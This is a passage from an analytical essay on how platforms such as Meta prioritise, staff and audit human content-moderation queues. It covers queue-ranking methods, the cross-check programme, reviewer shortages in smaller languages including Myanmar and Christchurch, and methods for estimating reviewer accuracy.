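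To avoid this, Meta used an upper confidence bound, which ranks each post by the highest severity that is plausible given the evidence rather than by the best estimate. If an established model's multiplier is 1.5 with a margin of 0.1, the system uses 1.6. If the new scam model's multiplier is 0.5 with a margin of 1.5, because so few decisions support it, the system uses 2.0, and reviewers see the posts flagged by the scam model first. As they review more of these posts, the margin shrinks and the multiplier settles near its true level. This let Meta add hand-written rules quickly, such as the one for racist emojis in 2021, and learn from reviewers' decisions how good they were.

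Learning requires using some of these reviews on posts that the system's best guess would have ranked lower. The method also misses posts that every model scores at zero, because no multiplier can raise a zero. Only a random sample would bring those posts to a reviewer.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that this kind of optimism still undervalues learning. It ranks an uncertain post as if it were more harmful, but ignores how a reviewer's decision would improve the software's handling of later posts of the same type. Their algorithm admits some posts solely to learn from them and moves these to the front of the queue. Only one such post can wait at a time, so learning can't use up the reviewers' capacity. The more common alternative is to set aside some reviewers to label posts for training, but Lykouris and Weng object that a fixed group can't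 adapt when the number of incoming posts rises or falls.

### The test of August 2021

Meta compared the new ranking with WPIE between 9 and 20 August 2021 in the Indonesian, Turkish, German, Hindi and North American markets, among others. Reviewers handled 963,908 jobs under the new ranking and 1,184,526 under WPIE. With reviewer capacity held fixed, the new ranking produced 13% more value (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). The researchers estimated that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to produce the same value.

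The gain is probably real, but the interval is wide enough that it could have been anything from negligible to a quarter. The hours are also hard to reconcile with the percentage. At 2,000 hours a year per reviewer, 780,000 hours is the work of 390 people, or 2.6% of Meta's 15,000 reviewers. But reviewers take the most valuable posts first, so each extra review should add less than the average one, and 13% more value should require more than 13% more reviewers. The mismatch may arise because the estimate covers only some markets or queues.

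Meta also measured success with its own formula, whose value depends on the company's severity scale, its constant and its predictions of future views. A ranking designed to increase this value should score well on it, but the test doesn't show whether users saw less of what they would call harmful. If the view predictions were wrong for some type of post, both the ranking and its measured success could be wrong in the same direction.

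The researchers dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets midway through the test because of "world events". The Taliban took Kabul while the test was running. Dropping them may have made the comparison cleaner, but those were the markets where reviewers most needed a ranking that could adapt to sudden change.

### Why turnaround jumps when reviewers are almost fully busy

Ordering the queue well cannot make up for too little spare capacity. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its queues before making them. It replays past jobs, reviewers' schedules and the growth of each post's views, so engineers can change the staffing or the ranking and see what would have happened.

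In one example, the company considered giving an additional queue to its reviewers in Texas, who had 1,660 hours available. This would have increased their work by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, and raised their utilisation, the share of available time spent on jobs, from 96.4% to 99.6%. Average turnaround time would have risen from 189 seconds to 1,343, or from about three minutes to 22.

Turnaround rose sevenfold in the simulation because posts arrive unevenly. A burst of posts creates a backlog, which reviewers can clear only in the time left after handling new posts. The change would have cut that spare time from 59 hours to 7, so each backlog would last much longer and more posts would join it. In simple queueing models, waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the spare share of capacity. Spare time fell by a factor of 8.4, close to the sevenfold rise in turnaround.

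Having reviewers idle 3.6% of the time kept the wait at three minutes, though a manager might mistake that idle time for waste. Queues for urgent material, such as suicide threats, need reviewers who are sometimes idle or who can interrupt less urgent work. The Texas example also concerns queues that reviewers can clear. If work exceeds capacity, turnaround has no stable average, and the backlog grows until the platform closes some posts unread.

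### Sending reviewers less when they are busy

The two thresholds in the previous section's example stay fixed however long the queue is. Lykouris and Weng show why this is inefficient. A borderline post that deserves review on a quiet night may not deserve it during an election, when reviewing it would delay hundreds of others.

The rule compares two losses each time a post arrives. One is the expected harm if software decides alone, from leaving up a bad post or removing a good one, added up over the period in which people would view it. The other is the delay the post would cause, which the rule estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The post enters the queue only if the first loss, after weighting, is larger, so the threshold for review rises as the queue grows and falls as it empties.

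The rule also changes which posts count as uncertain. Suppose posts of one type are all slightly harmful, while posts of another type are mostly very harmful but include a few valuable ones, such as war footage posted by a witness. Reviewing the second type would save the valuable posts, whereas software can safely remove the first type without review. But a threshold on the average score sends reviewers the first type, because its average is closer to the borderline.

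Lykouris and Weng prove that, as posts stay relevant for longer, the loss under their rule grows much more slowly than it does when software decides everything or people review everything. They assume that a reviewer always discovers whether a post is harmful. Real reviewers make mistakes, so sending them a post helps less than it does in the model, and it may help even less when they are under pressure.

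Classifier errors also disturb the order within the queue. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies what happens when software sorts posts into classes and ranks each class as if the sorting were correct. Suppose an hour's delay does 10 units of harm for a threat, 5 for harassment and 0.5 for a joke, and all three take equally long to review. A system that trusts the labels sends reviewers to the "threat" queue first. But if only 30% of the posts in that queue are threats and the rest are jokes, an hour's delay there does an average of 3.35 units of harm per post. If 90% of the "harassment" queue is harassment and the rest is jokes, the average there is 4.55, so reviewers should start with harassment. The paper's correction weights the harm from delay in this way, using the classifier's known pattern of errors.

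A platform therefore can't choose the best classifier for a queue by precision or recall alone. Two models can make the same number of mistakes, but one may confuse threats with jokes while the other confuses two kinds of spam that can wait equally long. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the model that leads to the least total harm from delay. Their scheduling rule beat the best of 672 versions of a reinforcement-learning scheduler in a simulation based on real online comments.

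### When to wait before reviewing a post

The proof by Lee and colleagues requires the harm from delay to follow a known curve that gets steeper the longer a post waits. But a post's views often surge and then die away, and nobody knows in advance which posts will surge. Makhijani and colleagues had already given this as one reason Facebook simulated its queues instead of relying on standard theory.

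Gocmen and colleagues use a small example to illustrate the problem of unpredictable views. A reviewer can handle one post per period, and each period brings one text and one video. The text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in total. The video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then do no more harm, while the other half go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods.

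A new video has higher current harm than a new text, 3 units against 2, and higher expected total harm, 15 against 10. Both standard rankings therefore have the reviewer check a new video every period and leave every text unread, which results in 10 units of harm per period. The reviewer can do better by letting each video run for one period first. If it goes viral, the reviewer removes it, and if it doesn't, the reviewer takes a new text. Every video then does 3 units of harm and half the texts do 10, for an average of 8 units per period. Waiting reduces harm by a fifth because the reviewer spends no time on videos that people have stopped watching.

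For real platforms, Gocmen and colleagues propose adding a post's recent views to a capped prediction of its future views, then multiplying the sum by the probability of a violation. The cap prevents a small chance of enormous reach from pushing a post to the front before it shows any sign of spreading. They tested the rule on the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, each assigned a random probability of violation, with capacity to review between 1% and 20% of the posts. The rule reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing rankings. It matched those rankings with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

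These savings come from a simulation in a project that Meta helped fund, and the improvement was smaller for patterns typical of advertisements. The simulation's invented probabilities were also unrelated to how a video spread, whereas a real scam may spread because it is a scam. More importantly, the rule counts all violating views equally. A platform that adopted it would have to account for severity, or a threat with 100 views would count for less than an insult with 200.

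### Who waits longest

When views drive the ranking, posts with small audiences end up near the bottom of the queue. A threat in a group of thirty people can put someone in danger but get far fewer views than a celebrity's mild insult. Speakers of smaller languages have a related problem, since even a widely read post in their language may have few views compared with others on the platform.

Harms that build up slowly also rank low. A video that promotes a fake cure may get 100 views an hour for years. Something newer is always spreading faster, so a ranking by current views may never bring the video to the top, even if it eventually misleads more people than most viral posts. Harassment can build up through dozens of messages that each look trivial, and a queue that ranks each message separately will place all of them low.

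Ranking queues by priority can leave whole groups of posts unreviewed. Makhijani and colleagues warn that a queue can starve if its reviewers can also work on a higher-priority queue. Facebook simulated two ways of dividing reviewers among 51 queues in three segments, A, B and C. Strict ranking meant finishing A before B and B before C. The alternative reserved 40% of assignments for B and gave the other 60% to A and C together, with A first.

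When there were few reviewers, strict ranking produced more value by the platform's own measure, because nearly all the work went to A, which held many of the most valuable jobs. With more reviewers, the reserved shares did better, because C also held valuable jobs and no longer had to wait behind everything in B.

A platform can also raise a post's priority the longer it waits. Facebook simulated a formula that added a waiting-time term to the probability that a report would need urgent escalation. Giving waiting time more weight reduced missed deadlines but made urgent reports wait longer. Facebook found a similar trade-off when it gave extra weight to posts about civic matters, health and COVID-19. Reviewers covered more of those posts but fewer other widely viewed ones, although a modest weight achieved at least half of the possible gain with little loss of coverage elsewhere. Extra weight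 for some posts takes reviews from others, so the platform should know which ones.

### Cross-check, a second queue for prominent users

Most review queues hold posts that software has not removed. Meta's cross-check programme, which aims to prevent mistaken removals, also covers posts that software or a reviewer has already found to break a rule. Facebook asked the Oversight Board to examine the programme in 2021, after the Wall Street Journal published internal documents showing that the company treated prominent users differently.

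The programme had two parts. The first guaranteed an extra review to accounts on special lists whenever Meta was about to act against one of their posts. The lists included politicians, media organisations, celebrities, advertisers and other business partners. The second part used an algorithm to rank other posts, and those ranked highly enough could get a second review. It covered some users from 2021 and everyone from early 2022. The ranking was based on the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the severity of the penalty, the predicted reach and the chance that the first decision was wrong.

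Because of the guarantee, regional teams had to deal with the listed accounts' posts before spending any remaining time on the ranked ones. If nobody reached a ranked post within two to four days, it dropped out of the queue and Meta enforced the original decision. Reviewers overturned about 80% of the original decisions they reviewed in this queue in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. The unread posts had lower ranks, so the error rate among them may have been lower, but the Oversight Board thought it highly likely that Meta was enforcing many mistakes its own algorithm had identified.

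Posts from listed accounts could not drop out in this way. They could go through as many as five rounds of review, including the original decision, and they stayed fully visible throughout. Meta removed a post only if every round found a violation, and a single finding of no violation ended the process and left the post up permanently. Meta aimed to complete the regional team's review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. A final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one item waited 222 days.

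The delay mattered because at times most of the posts that stayed up during review did break the rules. The share of first decisions that reviewers overturned ranged from 30% to 90% over the year. In the best-known case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, according to press reports cited by the Board. The Guardian reported that people viewed the video 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram before its removal more than a day later. Meta blamed a backlog, but the post should have been at the top of any queue ordered by severity, reach or likelihood of violation.

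Meta defended the programme as a protection for journalists, activists and others whose posts its systems wrongly remove. Meta was making 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily mistakes, and the Board accepted that Meta needed a way to catch them. But it concluded that the programme served business interests more directly than human rights. One criterion for a place on the lists was how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake, and Meta had no comprehensive system for deciding which journalists or human rights defenders to include. Meta also did not show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the extra reviews achieved their purpose.

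The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to separate users who need protection on human rights grounds from business partners, so that the two groups no longer competed for the same reviewers. It also asked Meta to hide or remove the most severe posts during the extra review and to hire enough reviewers for the volume it selected. Meta replied in March 2023. An update to Facebook's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) lists 11 recommendations as accepted in full, 15 in part, one still under assessment and five declined.

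Meta agreed to separate the two groups "wherever possible", but noted that an account can qualify under more than one category. It also agreed to use, when possible, reviewers who know the language and region. Separately from the review lists, Meta had exempted some accounts from particular rules. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* says the company cut this exemption list by more than half.

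Meta refused to let users apply for protection because it said bad actors would exploit the process. It also kept the names on the lists secret, as Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reported. Secrecy makes the lists harder to abuse, but it also keeps a journalist whose post Meta wrongly removes from finding out whether the politician she was writing about has a guarantee of review that she lacks.

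## Staffing for languages and emergencies

Even a post at the top of the queue has to wait until somebody who understands its language is at work. Meta's reviewers see an estimated one item in about 1,100, but that is an average over all languages and hours, and some languages have almost no reviewers. In its EU report for the first half of 2025, Meta listed 635 reviewers for German across Facebook and Instagram, but only three for Latvian, three for Estonian and one for Maltese. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Meta's review operation as a whole runs around the clock, but three people cannot cover Latvian for the whole week.

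### Forecasting, matching and spare capacity

To staff its queues, a platform forecasts how many items will need review in each language, on each subject and at each hour. It then has to find reviewers with the right combination of language and subject knowledge. Someone who reads Polish and knows financial scams may not recognise the slogans of a Polish extremist group, and a team of three can't include a specialist in every subject.

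Platforms reduce the staffing problem by separating out work that doesn't require a particular language. Meta, for example, sends nudity cases to a global pool of around 4,600 reviewers, which leaves the language teams more time for posts that only they can read.

A staffing forecast based on past reviews can repeat old gaps in language coverage. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, the company hired specialists after analysing which languages were most common in the reports its moderators reviewed. If nobody on the team reads a language, fewer reports in that language are likely to be reviewed, so this method will underestimate how many reviewers that language needs. Counting everything that users post or report in each language would be safer.

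The platform also needs spare capacity for surges. Suppose it normally gets 350 flagged posts a day in a small language, and its three reviewers can read 133 each, or 399 in total. Then a riot breaks out, and for five days it gets 3,500 flagged posts a day. After those five days, the reviewers are about 15,500 posts behind. When the volume returns to normal, they have time for only 49 extra posts a day, so clearing the backlog would take more than ten months. As in the Texas example in the previous section, a team that looks efficient because it is nearly always busy has almost no capacity for a surge.

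To keep up during the riot, the platform would need 27 reviewers at once. It can't hire the other 24 that week because reviewers need training. At Meta, training takes several weeks for reviewers who handle allegedly illegal content. Meta says its global scale lets it redeploy reviewers quickly in a crisis. That should work for Spanish, for which it lists 3,045 reviewers, but moving a Spanish reviewer to the Latvian queue would not help. For small languages, the extra reviewers have to be on call before the emergency.

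### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook in Myanmar is the best-known example of a platform that grew much faster than its ability to read its users' posts. Reuters reported in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. By June 2018, an Accenture operation in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing content from Myanmar's 18 million users, or 3.3 reviewers per million. In August 2017, between those two counts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh.

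Facebook's software could not make up for the shortage of reviewers who read Burmese. Most phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese with Zawgyi, a font that encodes characters differently from Unicode, the international standard. The same sentence could therefore reach Facebook as two different strings, and software built for one encoding would treat text in the other as nonsense. Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool turned a post urging people to kill Muslims into a remark about a rainbow, so a reviewer who relied on the translation would have left the post up.

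Activists and researchers had warned Facebook for years about its role in Myanmar. According to Reuters, the technology entrepreneur David Madden told staff at its headquarters in 2015 that the platform risked playing the part there that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of an attack by Muslims and Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Mark Zuckerberg later credited Facebook's systems with detecting these messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter in April 2018 that they had found the messages themselves and emailed the company, which had no proper channel for emergencies.

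The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission itself reported one post four times through Facebook's reporting system. The post labelled a human rights defender a traitor, and commenters called for his death. Each time, Facebook answered that the post broke no rule. It removed the post weeks later, after the mission turned to a contact at the company. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar.

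Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility and published it in November 2018. The company accepted the report's conclusion that it had not done enough before 2018 to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. By the time it published the report, Facebook had hired 99 Myanmar-language reviewers. Its software found 63% of the hate speech Facebook acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. That percentage excludes hate speech that neither software nor users found, so it doesn't measure how much remained.

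A shortage of reviewers who read Burmese can explain why reports waited and why Facebook learned so little about what was spreading. It doesn't fully explain the fact-finding mission's experience, since Facebook answered all four of the mission's reports and got the answer wrong each time. More reviewers with the same instructions and the same poor knowledge of the country could have given the same wrong answers sooner. Some of the abuse also came from the army. In August 2018 Facebook removed military-linked accounts and pages followed by almost 12 million people, but a reviewer who sees one post at a time would have had trouble recognising such an operation. Staffing figures also can't establish how much of the violence Facebook caused, a question the mission wanted independently investigated.

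### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. The broadcast was in English, so a shortage of moderators who understood the language was not the problem. The timeline comes from two posts Facebook published that month, *Update on New Zealand* and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*.

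| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Minutes 0 to 17 | Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast, and none of them reported it |
| Minute 29 | A user reported the recording for the first time, 12 minutes after the broadcast had ended |
| Within minutes of a call from the police | Facebook removed the video, which people had by then viewed about 4,000 times |
| First 24 hours | Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, of which it blocked more than 1.2 million at upload |

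Facebook's classifiers didn't recognise the attack because they had hardly any examples to learn from. Such classifiers need thousands of training videos, and first-person footage of mass shootings is rare. Footage of shooting games is common and looks similar, so lowering the threshold far enough to catch the attack could have filled the review queue with game videos.

User reports also failed. The attacker had posted a link on 8chan, a forum popular with extremists, so some early viewers may have approved of what they saw. When a report finally came, it went to an ordinary queue because Facebook prioritized reports about recent live videos only when the user chose suicide as the reason, and this user had not. Extra reviewers would have made no difference during the 17-minute broadcast because nothing had sent the video to them.

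Once someone had judged the video, Facebook blocked uploads that matched its hash. But users cropped the video, added logos or filmed it playing on another screen, and some of these versions no longer matched. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack. It eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct versions and shared their hashes with other companies. Someone had to judge each new version before software could block its copies, so hash matching created urgent work for people.

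The figures imply that Facebook blocked about 80% of the copies at upload, while around 300,000 appeared on the site before being removed. They cover only the copies Facebook found, so the true share blocked was lower if others escaped notice.

YouTube ran out of review capacity during the same surge. The Washington Post reported that users were at one point uploading a copy every second, and that YouTube removed suspected copies without waiting for human review. In effect, YouTube lowered its strict threshold for a few hours, at the risk of also removing news reports. This choice is easier to defend if a platform has decided beforehand when to make it and who can order it. To address the shortage of training examples, Facebook announced in September 2019 that London's Metropolitan Police would supply body-camera footage from officers' firearms training.

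### Reviewers per million users

Outsiders can use the DSA's staffing tables to look for the next gap in advance. The table below compares Meta, TikTok and X. Meta's figures are for the first half of 2025. TikTok's are for the first half of 2024 and come from *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). X's figures count reviewers by primary language. The numbers in brackets are reviewers per million Facebook users in the countries where people mainly speak the language. In the TikTok and X columns, Facebook's users are only a stand-in for the size of each language community. A dash means that Kroet gives no figure.

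| Language | Facebook users | Meta | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 2.3 million | 56 (24.3) | 8 (3.5) | 0 |
| German | 37.1 million | 635 (17.1) | 597 (16.1) | 69 (1.9) |
| French | 42.9 million | 606 (14.1) | 634 (14.8) | 67 (1.6) |
| Italian | 36.5 million | 343 (9.4) | – | 1 (0.03) |
| Polish | 24.5 million | 135 (5.5) | – | 0 |
| Lithuanian | 2.2 million | 11 (5.0) | 10 (4.5) | 0 |
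| Latvian | 1.1 million | 3 (2.7) | 10 (9.1) | 0 |

Some smaller languages have more reviewers per user than larger ones. Meta has more than four times as many reviewers per user for Croatian as for Polish. X has about a quarter as many EU users as Facebook, so its rates would be roughly four times higher if we counted its own users, but Italian would still have only about one reviewer for every nine million users. TikTok's current numbers are probably lower than those given here. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok's reviewing staff for the EU fell from 6,354 to 3,738 by the first half of 2026.

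Latvian now has fewer Meta reviewers per million Facebook users than Burmese had in mid-2018. A low ratio is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't mean Latvia faces the same danger Myanmar did, because the need for reviewers also depends on how much hatred people post and how close a country is to violence.

The largest ratios are the least reliable. Dividing Meta's 2,154 Portuguese reviewers by Portugal's 7.8 million Facebook users gives 276 per million, sixteen times the German rate. But many of these reviewers also handle posts from outside the EU, where most Portuguese speakers live, and the same is true for Spanish. Kroet notes that TikTok's eight Croatian reviewers also handle posts in Serbian, and X's teams work on posts from users worldwide.

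Reviewers who know several languages also make the counts hard to interpret. X lists 67 people with French as a primary language and 74 with it as a secondary language, but warns that the two tables overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice. In the reports for the second half of 2025, a reviewer can appear under every language in which they are proficient. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta had listed all its reviewers as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in English. Six months earlier, Meta had listed 310 for English, so anyone who compared the two reports without reading the notes would think it had hired thousands of English speakers. X's count of reviewers proficient in English was higher than its total number of reviewers.

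Some reviewers are listed without a language. YouTube reported 6,024 of them without explaining what they do, according to Trujillo and colleagues. At TikTok, this group grew from 413 to 1,508 between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, according to Kroet. Over the same period, the company's English, German and French teams shrank by a total of 1,092 people, almost exactly the number this group gained. TikTok may therefore have moved or relabelled most of these people. If it did, the fall in English reviewers is a poor measure of how many people could read an English post.

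### Weaker enforcement in less-resourced languages

Facebook's hate speech detection once worked in only 40 languages, according to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of research. Many of the languages it left out are spoken in developing countries where incitement on social media can have devastating effects. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, says that moderation error rates are still typically high in such languages because resources are limited. All four have millions of speakers but little training data.

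Reviewers are also unevenly spread across languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the staffing that six platforms reported between 2023 and 2024 with estimates of how much people post in each language. The estimates for X come from 375 million tweets, and those for YouTube from about 26,000 randomly chosen videos. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many reviewers as English on YouTube, but only 7.5% as many on X.

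The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reported that the same researchers found 16 million of X's users in the EU, or 14%, lived in countries where X had no reviewer for the national language. The figure was 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. Reviewers can still read some of what these users post. On X, the languages without reviewers accounted for an average of only 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official, and some of the rest would be in English. English is a questionable baseline, because nobody has established that X's 27 reviewers per million daily English posts are enough.

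*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates what such differences mean for hate speech. It uses the staffing that Twitter reported in 2023 and assumes that 31% of moderation work concerned hate. Under those conditions, reviewers could have seen about 25% of hateful tweets in German but about 1% in Spanish. Timely review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. These figures estimate what the staff could have done, and the real reviewers may have done better or worse.

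Meta's error figures are harder to interpret. Meta reversed 24.7% of its automated actions on Facebook posts in Maltese from the first half of 2025, compared with 10.7% in English. But the rate was also high in Italian, at 23.1%, and low in Estonian, at 6.4%. The low Estonian rate could mean that the software made few mistakes, or that few people complained and the three reviewers corrected little. The rate also excludes harmful posts that the software left up, which were the main problem in Myanmar.

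### What the platforms reply

TikTok says it covers at least one official language of every EU country. This is true of Malta and Ireland, where English is an official language, although Kroet found no TikTok reviewers for Maltese or Irish. A bilingual population makes this gap less serious, but an English-speaking reviewer still can't read a threat in Maltese. Virkkunen (2025) explained in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the DSA has no specific rules about moderation resources, though platforms must enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately.

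Meta's newest approach relies less on finding reviewers for each language. In March 2026, the company claimed that its more advanced AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before (Meta, 2026). It also said the systems can increase capacity in any language as needed and adapt quickly to regional code words and slang. If that is right, a Latvian post at three in the morning would no longer have to wait for a Latvian reviewer, and Meta would need more computing power, rather than 24 new recruits, to handle a sudden riot.

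However, the 98% is the share of people online who speak the covered languages, and Meta's announcement does not give the systems' accuracy for each language. Someone who speaks Quechua and Spanish might count as covered even if the software understands only Spanish. With about 6 billion people online, the remaining 2% would be some 120 million people. Meta could support its claim by publishing precision and recall for each language, measured on posts that fluent speakers have labelled. It would need to hire those speakers even for languages in which software makes nearly all the decisions.

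## Reviewers' pace, accuracy and mental health

Reviewers who know the right language still have little time for each post. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) cite earlier research in which moderators often had to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. At that pace, a moderator working eight hours without a break would make between 960 and 2,880 decisions.

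Meta's average is much lower, at an estimated 187 reviews per shift, or about one every two and a half minutes. This assumes a five-day week, whereas the earlier estimate of 133 a day assumed that all 15,000 reviewers worked every day. The review total behind both estimates is from 2021, but Meta gave the news agency AFP the same figure in June 2023, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. Reviewers may spend much of a shift on training, breaks and counselling, and a video takes longer than a caption. Moderators for Meta and TikTok in Spain could see about 200 videos in a day, according to a psychologist quoted in Onda Cero's *Veien fins a 200 vídeos traumàtics al dia* (2026).

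Moderators spend only part of most shifts on disturbing material. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average, they worked 33 hours a week and spent three hours a day on posts that might distress them. For 19 moderators in the Seattle area, the average was 4.7 hours a day.

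### Quotas and contracts

Silver, then Facebook's vice-president of operations, denied in her 2018 post *Hard Questions* that reviewers had to meet quotas. She said Facebook had guidelines for how long each type of content should take to review, which it used to plan staffing, but encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

When a contractor employs the reviewers, a platform's time guideline can become a quota in practice. Suppose a platform expects reviewers to check 60,000 posts a day at 30 seconds each, and pays a contractor for 500 hours of work. If reviewers need 45 seconds per post, they finish only 40,000 in that time. The contractor then has to hire more people at its own expense, ask for more money or tell its staff to hurry. The platform can truthfully say that it never set a quota for any reviewer. To judge the arrangement, an outsider would need to see how the contract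 sets the price, the turnaround time and the penalties for missing a target.

Companies have disclosed more about the pay and support in these contracts than about the pace. Meta says its contractors must pay above the industry standard in each market and provide on-site support from trained practitioners, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). In its Barcelona office, the contractor Telus paid moderators different wages depending on the language they worked in, according to a lawsuit described in AFP's *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*.

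### Audits and second reviews

In 2018 Facebook audited a sample of reviewers' decisions every week and regularly audited the auditors too. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, updated in November 2024, describes the same kind of check, in which an auditor reviews the same post again and compares the two decisions. Neither account gives the sample size or the accuracy Meta expects.

Small samples make individual scores unreliable. Suppose auditors check 50 of a reviewer's decisions each week and the target is 95%, so a reviewer passes with two errors and fails with three. Someone who is right 97% of the time will still fail about one week in five, and someone who is right 90% of the time will pass about one week in nine. Pooling four weeks of audits cuts the chances of these wrong results to about 4% and 1%, but a poor reviewer may then go undetected for a month. A contractor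 that disciplines people on weekly scores will punish many good reviewers and may teach them to avoid unusual answers, even correct ones.

An audit also measures agreement with the auditor, who can be wrong. Platforms can reduce individual mistakes by having two people review each post separately and asking a third to decide when they disagree. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Each post would need an average of 2.18 reviews, so Meta's two million daily reviews would cover about 917,000 posts.

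The improvement depends heavily on reviewers making mistakes independently. If half of the mistakes came from posts that mislead every reviewer, such as a joke that depends on local politics, the same procedure would lower the error rate only to 5.8%. Double review therefore makes most sense for severe penalties and for posts where reviewers differ because of haste or inattention. Adding a third reviewer helps little if all three follow the same wrong instructions.

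Meta says that reviewers' judgements of the same post vary when a policy is not prescriptive enough, although in theory they should reach the same decision. The company doesn't seem to publish how often reviewers disagree in ordinary review. The closest figures are the overturn rates of about 70% to 80% in the ranked part of cross-check, but that queue was weighted towards decisions likely to be wrong, so disagreement over ordinary posts should be much lower.

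### Estimating each reviewer's errors

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine several reviewers' answers about the same post, but it gives careful and careless reviewers equal weight. Facebook built a statistical system called CLARA to improve on this. According to Makhijani and colleagues, CLARA uses reviewers' decisions to estimate the prevalence of violations and each reviewer's confusion matrix, a table of how often the reviewer gives each answer, depending on which answer is correct. For a yes-or-no rule, the matrix gives the share of violating posts that the reviewer catches and the share of harmless posts that the reviewer wrongly marks as violating.

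An invented example shows why this helps. In a queue where 10% of posts break a rule, Ana catches 90% of those posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Ben catches 70% and wrongly flags 20%. If their mistakes are independent, their answers imply the following probabilities.

| Ana's decision | Ben's decision | Probability that the post breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Violation | 88% |
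| Violation | No violation | 43% |
| No violation | Violation | 4% |
| No violation | No violation | 0.4% |

A simple vote would treat both middle rows as ties and send them to a third reviewer. Using the error rates, the platform can accept Ana's answer in the third row and send only the second row to a third reviewer. Even the first row leaves a 12% chance that the post is harmless, which may be too high to justify closing an account.

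Software can estimate reviewers' error rates without an answer key if enough reviewers judge the same posts. A common method first treats the majority answer on each post as correct and calculates each reviewer's errors against it. It then gives more weight to reviewers who seem reliable, revises the answers and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Platforms need these error rates for their published figures as well as for managing staff, because labelling errors also distort the measured prevalence of violating posts.

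Like double review, the basic method works badly when reviewers share a mistake. If everyone misreads the same slang word, their answers will agree, and the software will rate them all as accurate. Detecting the mistake requires posts labelled by people with different knowledge, such as native speakers from the region or specialists in the subject.

### Two wrong removals without a reason

In a case before the Oversight Board (2022), two reviewers wrongly removed an Urdu-language news report about the Taliban, which they classified as praise of a dangerous organisation. Meta's policy allows such reporting, but neither reviewer applied the exception. Meta could not tell the Board why, because reviewers do not have to record a reason beyond the type of violation.

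Without the reviewers' reasons, Meta can't tell what went wrong. The reviewers may have misread the Urdu, forgotten the exception, or considered it and decided that the report did not qualify. Depending on the cause, Meta would need to test language skills, retrain reviewers or rewrite the rule.

Meta's instructions may have contributed. The company told the Board that it removes content when a user's intention is unclear, and that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent because inferring it makes decisions more subjective and inconsistent. This rule should make reviewers agree more often, but if it leads them to remove ambiguous news reports, they will agree on wrong decisions, and their agreement will look like accuracy. The Board also asked for accuracy rates for the bans on praise and support, but Meta answered only in part.

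If a decision takes 30 seconds and writing a one-sentence reason takes another 15, requiring a reason for every decision would cut reviewers' capacity by a third. A platform could instead require written reasons for a random sample and for the most severe penalties. For other posts, reviewers could mark which exceptions they had considered on a short list, which would have narrowed down what went wrong in this case.

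### How much distress moderators report

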